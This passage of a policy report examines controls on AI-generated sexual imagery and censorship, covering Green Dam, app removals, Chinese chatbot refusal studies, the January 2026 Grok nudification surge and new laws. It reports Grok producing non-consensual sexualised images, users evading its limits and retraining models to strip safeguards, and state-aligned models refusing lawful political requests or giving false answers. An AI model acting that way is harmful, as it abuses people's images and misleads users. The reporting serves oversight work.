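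Whoever issues the licences could also misuse them. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote shutdown is political, because a few chip-producing countries, above all the United States, could switch off computers in other countries. Some researchers would require a majority of a group of governments to agree first, but nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail. O'Gara and colleagues warn that careless designs could also help governments spy on legitimate work.

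Hardware controls suit large projects better. A group training a powerful model for weapons research would need many chips, so counting and locating them could expose the project. Ansari argues that imperfect protection would be enough if cheating cost companies and criminal groups more than compliance, and if a government's tampering left evidence for inspectors. But these controls depend on a handful of companies making nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari fears that production will spread before the controls are ready.

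### Checking who rents computing power

Many people who need a lot of computing power rent it instead of buying chips. The companies that rent it out can already suspend customers, and often do. They could also check who their customers are, who owns them and what they want the computers for, much as banks do. Ansari rates such checks as feasible in the near term. A US executive order of October 2023 required them for foreign customers, but the government revoked it in January 2025.

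Egan and Heim, whom Ansari cites, suggest that providers track how many hours of chip time each customer uses and set warnings for when the total approaches a legal threshold. This protects privacy, because the provider wouldn't have to look at the customer's data or code, but it detects only large projects. A nudify service may need little computing power, and its bills would look like those of any other photo-editing company. An identity check would be more useful, because it could give the police a name after a victim complained. The provider could then shut down the service.

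In *Beyond Training*, Ansari explains why identity checks are harder when customers run models than when they train them. Customers who train models tend to be large, easy to identify and committed to long jobs, whereas requests to models already in use arrive in enormous numbers, often from other programs. A company that rents a server to a nudify service may know who owns the service but nothing about its users.

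A customer rejected by one provider can try another, or move to a country with looser rules. To prevent this, providers would have to share information and governments would have to coordinate their rules.

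## How have governments turned these controls to censorship?

Most of these controls would work as well against a dissident's website as against a nudify app. A government that wants to suppress political speech can build its own control, repurpose one that a company built, or pressure a company that runs one.

### Green Dam

On 19 May 2009, China's industry ministry told computer makers to include Green Dam, a filter meant to protect young people from harmful material, with every PC sold in mainland China after 1 July. The government had paid to make it free for a year. People in China had bought nearly 40 million computers the year before, according to CECC's *Chinese Government Requires Censorship Software To Accompany Computers Sold After July 1* (2009), an analysis by a US government commission on China. The ministry did not post the order on its website until 9 June. Lenovo, the top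 PC seller in China, agreed to comply, while Dell was still deciding in early June.

OpenNet Initiative's *China's Green Dam* describes how the software behaved in tests. One version blocked pornography and gay websites by keyword. A setting labelled only "language processing" also blocked political and religious material, usually by shutting down the whole browser. It also closed Notepad, a text editor, when someone typed the address of a website about Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. An update then removed most of the pornography filter, probably by mistake, leaving the program useful only for blocking political and religious material.

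Green Dam could update itself without telling the PC's owner, so its list of targets could change at any time. The founder of the company that made it said the list covered only pornography, but users couldn't read the list to check. They could uninstall the program, though OpenNet Initiative expected many to leave it running because people seldom change what comes with a computer. *Analysis of the Green Dam Censorware System* (Wolchok, Yao and Halderman, 2009) showed that the program also let any website a user visited take control of the PC.

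Nineteen trade associations, the US government and many people in China objected. Two Beijing lawyers filed requests for information, two professors complained to the State Council, and even the state-run *China Daily* asked who would decide what to block. On 30 June, the day before the deadline, the ministry postponed the plan. It later said home users would not have to install the software, although schools kept it.

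### Blocklists that grew

BT, Britain's largest carrier, introduced a system in 2004 to block web pages on the IWF's list of child abuse images. In 2011, film studios asked the High Court to make BT use the same system against Newzbin2, a site that helped people find pirated films. The judge agreed, noting that BT would only have to apply technology it already used for another purpose. The order suppressed no political speech, and BT could contest it in open court. But the studios would have had a harder case if BT had needed to build the system from scratch.

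Russia extended its blocking from harmful content to politics. A 2012 law let officials order carriers, without prior court approval, to block pages with child abuse images, instructions for making drugs or encouragement to commit suicide. A second law, passed in December 2013, let prosecutors demand immediate blocks on calls to join unauthorised protests. In March 2014, about six weeks after that law took effect, Russian carriers blocked three opposition news sites and the blog of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2020 that Russia had violated the news sites' freedom of expression, but it couldn't make Russia lift the blocks.

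### Removing apps

Apple and Google removed an app in which Navalny's team recommended candidates on the first day of Russia's parliamentary election in September 2021, after Russian officials had threatened to prosecute the companies' local staff. In July 2024, Apple removed several VPN apps from its Russian store at the communications regulator's demand. The removals made the carriers' blocks harder to avoid.

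Apple has also removed apps to satisfy China. In October 2019, after criticism in Chinese state media, it delisted HKmap Live, which people in Hong Kong used to track police during protests. In the summer of 2023, shortly before China's rules on generative AI took effect, it removed ChatGPT-like apps from its Chinese store and told developers they needed a licence.

In the United States, Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting the locations of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers, on 2 October 2025. Attorney General Pam Bondi told Fox News that "we reached out to Apple today demanding they remove the ICEBlock app". Apple said it had acted on information from law enforcement about safety risks. A gunman had attacked an ICE office in Dallas the previous month. Sellers (2026) reports in *Apple says it removed the ICEBlock app over fears of agents’ safety* that Apple still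 gives officers' safety as its reason, but acknowledges that some of the concerns came from the administration.

People could still use HKmap Live through its website. ICEBlock had neither a website nor an Android version (Tsai, 2025, *ICEBlock Removed From the App Store*), so delisting would eventually make it unusable. Existing users could presumably keep the app, but without updates or a way to move it to a new phone.

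Apple removed other apps at the same time, including Eyes Up, an archive of videos of ICE operations. Safety is a weaker explanation for this removal, because Eyes Up didn't show officers' current locations and moderators reviewed each video before publishing it. Apple had approved the app a month earlier but now told its developer, Mark Hodges, that it broke a rule against "mean-spirited" content, according to *Rosado et al. v. Bondi et al.* from FIRE, a free-speech organisation whose lawyers represent Hodges. Facebook, which can remove one group without affecting the rest of its app, then disabled a Chicago group of nearly 100,000 members for reporting ICE sightings. Bondi claimed credit for that removal too.

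Hodges and the group's founder, Kassandra Rosado, sued in February 2026. Two months later, a federal judge ruled that officials had probably violated the First Amendment by demanding the removals and hinting at prosecution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rosado v. Bondi*. The US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) barred officials from taking any "formal or informal" action to pressure Apple over Eyes Up or Facebook over the group. On 12 November, the government agreed to make the ban on such pressure permanent, according to FIRE's *VICTORY*.

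The order came 13 months after the removals and restrains only the government. Apple had rejected Hodges's appeal and can still keep Eyes Up out of its store. Focal News' *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026) notes that the app remained available on Google's store and the web. ICEBlock's developer has brought a separate case, described in Bloomberg Government's *Bondi, Noem Sued for Pushing Apple to Block Anti-ICE App* (2025), that also targets officials and not Apple.

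### China's rules for chatbots

China has applied its system for censoring social media to AI. The government states what companies must not publish, and the companies work out how to prevent it. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, set out the rules that took effect on 15 August 2023:

- Generative AI must uphold "core socialist values". It must not produce content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity.
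- Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before launch.
- Companies must use lawful training data, screen for illegal content and retrain their models to prevent it.

By November 2025, 611 AI services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

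The rules affect both the weights and the API. During an enforcement campaign from April to July 2025, the regulator reported that the AI company BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources. It also reported that the security company 360 and another firm had improved their software for blocking "politically sensitive and pornographic content".

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No model from outside China refused more than 3% of the time. The ChatGLM version predated the 2023 rules, which may explain its low rate, but one model is weak evidence for this.

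Some answers were more troubling than the refusals because they were misleading or false. One Chinese model's answer about internet censorship omitted the Great Firewall, the national system for blocking foreign websites, and described the government as managing the internet lawfully. Another model's answer identified Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for models from outside China.

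Training data could account for some of this, since decades of censorship have removed many subjects from the Chinese internet. But switching to English didn't close most of the gap, as it should have if training data were the whole explanation, and the gap shrank on topics that Chinese censors tolerate. This makes deliberate restriction likely, although Pan and Xu caution that they can't prove the rules caused it.

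Similar patterns appear in Russia. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused very often when asked in Russian about political figures. However, some apparent refusals were only statements that the model didn't recognise the person.

### The same petition in two countries

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, sent each model the same requests about lawful, peaceful politics several times, changing only the place names and the word for the government. This method separates censorship from general caution more fully than comparing models from different companies does. Four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. Kimi, for example, gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian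 city but declined to help with the same petition in a Chinese one.

The Chinese models were especially reluctant to help people organise. They refused 53.7% of requests to mobilise people in *support* of the government, compared with 23.6% of requests that only expressed support. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors often tolerated criticism but removed posts that might bring people together. The models were less tolerant of criticism, refusing 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. Three of the four models could usually tell such criticism from organising. In a separate test that asked them only to classify the requests, they correctly labelled it as not mobilising anyone about 95% of the time.

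One possible reason is that a Chinese company can be punished for a forbidden answer but loses little by refusing a lawful request. Liu and colleagues also consider whether ordinary safety training made the models refuse political requests, but their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. American models also refused 22.9% of the requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy. They aren't subject to China's rules at home, so a difference in refusal rates between countries doesn't by itself prove state censorship.

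Users abroad who download a model get any restrictions built into its weights, but not those the company applies through a filter at the API. Liu and colleagues couldn't separate these two kinds of restriction. The two small open-weight models they tested refused 36.8% of requests about China and 22.2% of requests about a foreign democracy, but one of the models was American, so these figures are weak evidence about Chinese weights.

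DeepSeek's R1 provides more direct evidence that restrictions can be built into a model's weights. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity released a version that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 topics censored in China. Perplexity would not have needed to retrain the model if the restrictions had existed only on DeepSeek's servers. The retraining also shows that a company with the necessary skills can remove such restrictions from open weights, though most people who use a downloaded model will never try.

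### Political pressure in democracies

Elected governments also try to influence what models say about politics. In February 2024, an Indian minister accused Google of breaking the law after its Gemini model gave an unflattering answer when asked whether India's prime minister was a fascist. On 1 March, the government told companies to seek permission before offering untested models to Indians. It dropped that requirement two weeks later, after an industry outcry.

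In July 2025, President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and treats "diversity, equity and inclusion" as an ideology that developers shouldn't build into a model's answers. Companies can meet part of the requirement by disclosing documents such as the standing instructions they give a model.

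The American order is much narrower than the Chinese rules. A company that ignores it may lose federal contracts but can keep selling the same model to everyone else and can challenge the government in court, while a Chinese company that ignores the rules can't lawfully offer its service to the public. A government also has a legitimate interest in the quality of the software it buys.

But officials still decide what counts as neutral, and their decisions could affect people who have nothing to do with the government. Training a separate model for federal customers is expensive, so a company might change its answers for everyone to keep a large contract. The public would see the new answers without knowing why they had changed.

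### Will governments extend any control they get?

Critics of a new control often argue that governments will eventually use it for more than its original purpose. The argument has four premises:

1. Building the control is the expensive part, and adding a target costs little.
2. The control works on other targets.
3. Some future government will want to use it on them.
4. Laws, companies and public opinion won't prevent this.

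The BT case supports the first two premises, since the judge thought it relevant that the system already existed. Russia's blocklist supports all four. China's campaign against "vulgar" websites in January 2009 is another example. Its main target appeared to be pornography, but CECC reports that website employees felt growing pressure to control political content as well, and the authorities closed a blog host over material about current events.

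Some controls are harder to turn to censorship than others. A classifier that recognises nudity can't recognise a protest leaflet, so somebody would have to train a new one. A filter that follows written rules, like Anthropic's, is easier to redirect, because a government could demand that the company add a subject to the rules.

The third premise is probably true over a long enough period, but it can also weaken the argument, because a government determined to censor doesn't need an existing filter. China, for example, commissioned and paid for Green Dam. Existing controls matter more to governments with limited money or legal powers, because they might let those governments do something they couldn't otherwise afford or justify.

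It is also hard to know how often governments extend filters beyond their original purpose, because the extended ones get most of the attention. BT's system blocked only child abuse images for seven years, and nobody has counted how many others have never been extended.

Most of the dispute is therefore about the fourth premise. Courts have stopped some abuses, including Pennsylvania's blocking law and the pressure on Apple over Eyes Up. But courts can act only when someone sues, and Hodges and Rosado had unusually good evidence because Bondi had boasted about the removals. An official who made the same demand in a private phone call would be much harder to sue. Court rulings also work only if the government obeys them, as the Russian case shows.

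Publicity helped to stop Green Dam. Researchers could run the program on their own computers and show that it blocked politics, without the government publishing its list. Carrier blocks would be easier to check if their lists were published, and a leaked copy of Italy's piracy list let researchers find hundreds of mistakes. But exposing the mistakes didn't automatically fix them, and publishing a list of child abuse sites would help people find them. Giving an independent inspector access to the list would be a reasonable substitute for publishing it.

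A time limit on blocking, like the one most Spanish carriers apply to football blocks, restores access to wrongly blocked sites and makes a government justify a block again if it wants to keep it, but it doesn't prevent the government from adding political targets.

### Where is censorship easiest to impose and hardest to see?

Governments can censor more easily when only a few companies have to comply. Users are better protected if they can see the block, appeal it and find another service.

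| Layer | Who must comply | Can users see the block? | Can anyone appeal? | Can users go elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer of each model | They see refusals but may miss omissions | Users can complain to the developer | Yes, if other models are available |
| API | Every host that serves the country | They see refusals but may miss omissions | Users can appeal if the host allows it | Yes, unless every host follows the same rule |
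| App | The operator of each app | Usually, because a group or feature disappears | Often, to the operator | Usually, to another app |
| App store | Mainly Apple and Google | They can't find the app but may not learn why | The developer can, but users usually can't | Yes, if the app has a website or a version for another phone |
| Carrier | Every carrier, such as the 78 providers in Düsseldorf | A block may look like a connection fault | Sometimes the site's owner can | Sometimes, with a VPN |
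| Device | Computer makers, or Apple and Google for phones | Often, as when Green Dam closed a browser | Seldom, though owners could uninstall Green Dam | Yes, if they control the device or can get another |

App stores are the easiest for governments to pressure, because two companies control most of the market and a single request may be enough. Carriers are more numerous, but they need licences and can't leave the country, so a government can usually make them obey.

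Controls at another layer often determine whether users can switch services. A person in China who dislikes a domestic chatbot's answers can't easily switch to ChatGPT, because China began blocking it in February 2023. The restrictions in Chinese models would matter much less without that block.

Censorship in the weights may be the hardest to notice. A blocked website produces an error and a deleted app is missing from the store, but a model can leave something out and still give a fluent answer that looks complete. A student who asks about Liu Xiaobo and reads that he was a Japanese scientist has no reason to suspect censorship, and even one who spots the mistake may take it for an ordinary error, since all models make them.

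Refusals are easier to notice, but only the person who asked sees them, whereas anyone who had read a social media post might notice that a censor had deleted it. An app built on the model may also pass a refusal on to users who don't know which model they are using.

Researchers can also miss censorship if they test in the wrong language. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the Chinese models avoided the request without refusing it in 23% of answers, compared with 2% in English. For instance, they directed the user to official channels. A test that counted only outright refusals would have missed most of the censorship.

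Government censorship may sometimes affect a model's answers without any order to the company that built it. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of Chinese censorship in every model it tested. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English, probably because the models learned from text that censors had already shaped. No official had to contact OpenAI or Anthropic, so users have nobody to sue and no decision to appeal.

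Censorship is easier to study in open-weight models because researchers can download the model, ask it thousands of questions and keep a copy to compare with the next version. If a company offers a model only through its own servers, it can change the model's answers overnight, and outsiders can no longer test the old version.

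## What happened when Grok's sexual images were fought at every layer?

In January 2026, an AI company, an app store and three governments tried within a few weeks to stop abusive sexual images generated by Grok. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. xAI controlled several layers because it trained and hosted the model, ran the Grok app and website, and published many of the images on X.

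### How the images spread

xAI launched an image generator called Grok Imagine in 2025, with a "spicy mode" for adult content. According to Fortune (2026), the problem snowballed in late December, when Grok apparently began granting large numbers of requests to alter photographs that other people had posted. Grok has a public account on X. A user could reply to a woman's photograph and ask the account to put her in a bikini, and it would post the result in public, where she might see it herself.

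Most people who called on Grok were replying to someone else's post. For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts mentioning the account between 25 December and 1 January. Over 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of cases the person replying had not written the original post. In at least a quarter of the 50,000 posts, the user asked for an image.

On 31 December, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, and interest surged. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many.

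### How many were sexual?

Conger and colleagues used two AI models to analyse 525,000 images from the first week of January. One model picked out images containing women, and the other judged whether those images were sexual. The journalists then checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. It classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and scaled this up to everything Grok had posted:

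12,995 / 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3 million

CCDH's figure is higher partly because it included men and children. Its definition was also broad enough to count pictures of people in underwear or swimwear. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* adds that CCDH did not assess whether people had consented to the edits. Some users presumably altered pictures of themselves, as Musk did.

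The number of sexualised images of children is much less certain. CCDH found 101 in its sample, which implies about 23,000 in total, though sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Bouchaud found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing in a different set of 20,000 images, mostly from before the surge. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but 23,000 is the central estimate rather than a minimum, and CCDH's category was wider than abuse material.

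Even by the lower overall estimate, filtering requests to Grok's public account would have been unusually easy because so many of them were harmful. If 41% of requests were harmful, and a mediocre filter caught 95% of those but wrongly blocked 5% of the rest, about 93% of its blocks would have been correct.

### xAI's own limits

On 8 January, X limited image creation by Grok's account to users who paid for premium features. Conger and colleagues report that this significantly reduced the number of images, but they don't say by how much. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) points out that free users could still make such images elsewhere, including on Grok's own website and app.

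On 14 January X went further and said it had stopped the account from editing pictures to put real people in revealing clothing, worldwide and for paying users too. It also said it would block such images where they were illegal. The account then largely stopped producing bikini pictures, although it still put women in some other close-fitting outfits. The worldwide restriction did not apply to the app or website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

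To test what Grok would still produce, nine Reuters reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January, and 29 of 43 on 27 and 28 January. The rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few requests the fall could be due to chance.

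In 17 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had told Grok that the pictures would be used to degrade the person, so xAI did not have to guess the user's intent, as hosts often do. It lacked either a filter that acted on this information or the will to install one.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama all refused identical or very similar requests, so a working limit was possible. Their limits weren't perfect either. A WIRED investigation cited by Ding and colleagues found that people had used ChatGPT and Gemini to strip women in photographs down to bikinis.

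### Apple's private threat

In early January, three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores until Musk dealt with the problem. The senators contrasted this failure to act with how quickly the two companies had removed apps for reporting immigration enforcement, according to *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office.

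Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store, but it left both Grok and X up. Its letter to the senators, dated 30 January, became public only in April, when NBC News obtained it. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* reports that Apple found both apps broke its rules and demanded a plan for better moderation. Apple rejected xAI's first update because the changes "didn't go far enough". It then decided that X had largely fixed its problems, but rejected Grok again and warned that it might remove the app. After more changes, Apple approved a later version of Grok.

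Holding back updates until Apple was satisfied was a better use of a store's power than delisting would have been, because people who used Grok for other things kept their app. It also put pressure on the Grok app itself, which X's worldwide restriction had not covered. But because Apple did this in private, nobody outside could question the standard it applied, and other developers learned nothing from it for three months.

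### Three countries block Grok

Around 10 January, Indonesia became the first country to suspend Grok, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). Malaysia followed on 11 January and the Philippines on 16 January.

eWeek's *Grok AI Still Operational in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* (2026) reported on 19 January that Grok had remained reachable in both countries throughout. Carriers had blocked it only by name, and in Indonesia the block reportedly covered the app but not the website. A reply from Grok's own account to one user described the Malaysian block as "pretty lightweight". eWeek calls the blocks ineffective but doesn't report how many people kept using Grok, and many casual users may have given up.

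Even a perfect block would have stopped only people in Malaysia from using Grok. Someone in another country could still have altered a photograph of a Malaysian woman and posted it.

The blocks also stopped harmless use. In Bouchaud's data, about a quarter of the posts that called on Grok asked for an image, and about half of the images showed people in minimal clothing. If those proportions held in Southeast Asia, about one request in eight led to a sexualised picture. A carrier that blocked every request would have stopped about seven others, many of them ordinary questions, for every one that produced such a picture.

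The Philippines lifted its block on 21 January, after five days. ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) quotes an official who said his agency had checked xAI's safeguards and was satisfied. Malaysian officials met X representatives, also on 21 January, and restored access soon afterwards without specifying what the company had changed. Indonesia restored access on 1 February on the strength of a written commitment from X, and described the restoration as conditional and under strict supervision.

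### Barrier or bargaining pressure?

The blocks seem to have worked better as bargaining pressure than as a way to keep users out. Some users got around them, but all three governments got a response from X within weeks, and all three restored access once it had promised or introduced safeguards. To put pressure on the company, a block only has to hurt it somehow, such as through bad publicity or the loss of users who don't bother to get around the block.

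The effect of the bargaining is much harder to determine. X announced its worldwide restriction three days after Malaysia's block, but by then Britain had opened an investigation, American senators had demanded that the apps be removed, and Apple may already have been rejecting updates. The Philippine block can't have caused the restriction, because it began two days after X's announcement. Reuters' tests show that Grok was still making sexualised images after Malaysia and the Philippines had restored access, but the reporters were in the United States and Britain, so the tests don't show whether xAI had set stricter limits in Southeast Asia.

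X applied its main restriction everywhere at once, so countries that blocked Grok can't be compared with countries that didn't. The surge might also have faded without any intervention, since it took off with a celebrity's joke and such crazes often pass.

xAI was an unusually good target for pressure. It had a well-known owner, a place in the app stores and staff who could attend a meeting with a regulator. Even so, it had some reason to hold out. On 6 January, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. The anonymous owner of a nudify site has far less to lose from a block and may not reply to a regulator at all.

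### What no response touched

Ding and colleagues used more than a hundred sources to map the technologies behind sexual deepfakes. They identified 11 kinds of technology and grouped them by five roles. Most of the 11 kinds played no part in the response to Grok.

| Role | Technologies | Response in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets | None |
| | AI models | xAI didn't say whether it had changed the model |
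| | Apps and websites that give access to models | xAI's limits, Apple's demands and the national blocks |
| Distribution | Social networks and other channels | X restricted what Grok's account could post |
| Discovery | App stores | Apple threatened removal |
| | Deepfake communities, search engines, advertising platforms | None |
| Infrastructure | Developer platforms | None |
| | Hosting, domain name and sign-in services | Carriers blocked Grok by name |
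| Monetisation | Payment processors | None |

Ding and colleagues treat X's decision to limit access to paying users as involving payment processors, but those companies only had to collect money, not cut anyone off. Their map also has no separate place for users' devices, and none of the responses to Grok relied on filters on those devices.

The gaps matter because people whom Grok refuses can look elsewhere. One audit that Ding and colleagues cite found that searches for terms such as "nudify" on Google, Yahoo and Bing all led to nudify apps within the first 20 results. Another examined 85 nudify websites and found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or delivery services for 62 of them, and that 53 let visitors sign in through Google. A Telegram channel with thousands of members was devoted to getting past Grok's limits. Nobody has measured how many Grok users moved to other services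 in January, so abuse may have fallen less than the number of images on X did.

Earlier cases suggest what pressure on these other companies can do. Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in 2018, and many members moved to a site called MrDeepFakes, which hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. The site closed in May 2025, saying that a critical service provider had cut it off permanently and that it had lost data. Withdrawing a service the site couldn't replace seems to have done more than Reddit's ban, although the lost data may have mattered as much.

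### The rest of 2026

By April, Grok was making far fewer sexualised images of people without their consent than in January, but it hadn't stopped. NBC News documented dozens from the previous month, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store*. A smaller group of users was still getting round the restrictions. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit material still on Grok's platform. Hosting images is a different problem from generating them, and an easier one to fix because the company can delete them.

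The official investigations have moved much more slowly than the blocks. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened its case against X on 12 January. On 3 February, it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to a Digital Policy Alert timeline. The Online Safety Act covers chatbots only if they let users interact with each other, search the internet or produce pornography, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. Ofcom could therefore pursue X over pictures posted there, but it couldn't investigate xAI, which owned the separate app and website where most of Reuters' requests had succeeded.

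Ofcom tested X and Grok on X in February and March. On 14 October, it narrowed the case to illegal content, after X fixed an unrelated fault that had let unverified accounts see pornography. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the case as open, with no finding yet on whether X broke the law. If X did, Ofcom could fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can also ask a court to act at two layers where nobody acted in January, by making payment companies and advertisers withdraw their services or making carriers block the site.

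On 26 January, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025.

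An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect the same week Vergnolle published these findings. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced the ones that already applied to X.

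## On whom do current laws place the duty?

Several new laws about AI output, including the EU's ban on nudification tools, differ on who must prevent the harm. Some put the duty on whoever makes a tool, and others on the company that runs an app, hosts a picture or controls a phone's operating system.

### Models and tools

A ban on tools for making fake nudes has to distinguish them from ordinary image software. Mai and colleagues describe three tests that legislators have used. Texas's intent test covers an AI system only if someone develops or distributes it with the sole intent of producing abusive images, so it would presumably not cover a system whose developer had a second, genuine purpose. Tennessee's law on child abuse images uses a design test, which depends on what the tool was designed to do. Minnesota uses a function test, which depends only on what the tool does.

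Mai and colleagues group the UK's law with the first two, but the law's wording is more objective. Since 29 June 2026, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt or supply a generator of fake intimate images. Prosecutors have to show that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the maker had produced or supplied it for that use, but they don't have to prove what the maker privately intended. The offence can cover model weights as well as apps, because it extends to programs, electronic information and services. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. People have a defence if they prove they took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual images.

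A parallel offence for tools that generate child abuse images goes further, since it also covers possession and carries up to five years in prison. The official text of the Act lists its start date as not yet set.

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, which took effect on 1 August 2026, prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app or program from allowing people to use it to nudify a picture of an identifiable person. It also bans advertising such a service. It exempts tools that require substantial technological or artistic skill from the user, which presumably protects conventional photo editors.

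Unlike the British offence, the Minnesota law has no defence for a company that took reasonable steps. The maximum penalty is $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. If people made 100,000 attempts to undress someone with an app and its filter stopped 99.9% of them, the other 100 could cost the company $50 million. A court might decide that a company doesn't "allow" what it tries hard to stop, but the law doesn't define the word. The law also doesn't mention consent, so it would stop adults from using such an app on photographs of themselves.

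The EU's ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material has applied since 2 December 2026, including to systems already on the market. According to the introduction to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider breaks the ban if it offers a system intended to make such material. It also breaks the ban if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of a more general system that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Acceptable safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs and detecting abusive users, so a provider can choose the layer that suits its product. Violations carry the highest fines under the EU's AI Act, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

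In April, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2026) argued that careful open-source providers shouldn't be liable when other people misuse or jailbreak their systems. The final text partly reflects this view. Safeguards only have to withstand foreseeable circumvention that requires no significant technical modification, and a provider's duty to fix problems afterwards depends partly on how it released the system. Retraining a model to remove its safeguards is presumably a significant modification, even though it can cost very little.

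The EU and Minnesota laws also cover different pictures. The EU's ban excludes realistic images in which the intimate parts stay covered, so it would not cover many of the bikini pictures that Grok made in January. Minnesota's definition of "intimate part", taken from a criminal statute, includes the inner thigh, so its law might well cover a bikini picture.

### What would someone have to prove?

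According to Mai and colleagues, no one has yet been prosecuted under the British or American laws against abusive image generators, so courts have no precedent. In Britain, an advertisement promising to undress classmates would be good evidence of a tool's purpose. Investigators who find only a model on a hard drive, without prompts, pictures or a description, would have to show that somebody had specialised it for abuse. Showing that it can make nudes wouldn't be enough, because many general-purpose models can do that.

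Mai and colleagues discuss several possible kinds of evidence:

- Training data: statistical tests can estimate whether a model learned from a particular picture. They work better on small add-on files trained on a few images, as many abusive models are, but still produce too many false positives for a court. Investigators also have to know which picture to look for.
- Propensity: researchers could measure how readily the model produces sexual images compared with other content.
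- Uplift: they could measure how much better the altered model is at making abusive images than the original. An add-on to a model that already makes convincing nudes might show little uplift, whatever its maker wanted.

A user may also combine a general editing model with an add-on that reproduces one person's face, though neither is an abusive image generator by itself.

Minnesota's test depends on a tool's function rather than its purpose, but someone must still identify that function, which is hard when ordinary editing tools use the same operations. Testers can check what a tool can do by asking it to undress a fictional person, as the app-store audits did, although the law protects only identifiable people.

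The exemption for technical skill is also hard to apply to a user who installs a model, chooses an add-on and marks the clothing to replace. This takes more skill than typing "remove her clothes" but less than repainting a photograph by hand.

In Europe, much will depend on the word "reproducible". Suppose a filter fails on one attempt in 100, and each attempt is independent:

chance of at least one success in 100 attempts = 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

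A regulator might call that filter adequate when looking at single requests, but not when considering a persistent user. The EU's text refers to state-of-the-art measures and a sufficient reduction in likelihood, but does not specify a failure rate.

Britain has created a legal defence for organisations that the government authorises to test AI systems for these abuses, but it isn't operational yet. The United States has no equivalent, so American developers and researchers may break the law by checking whether a safeguard against child abuse images works.

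### xAI's challenge in Minnesota

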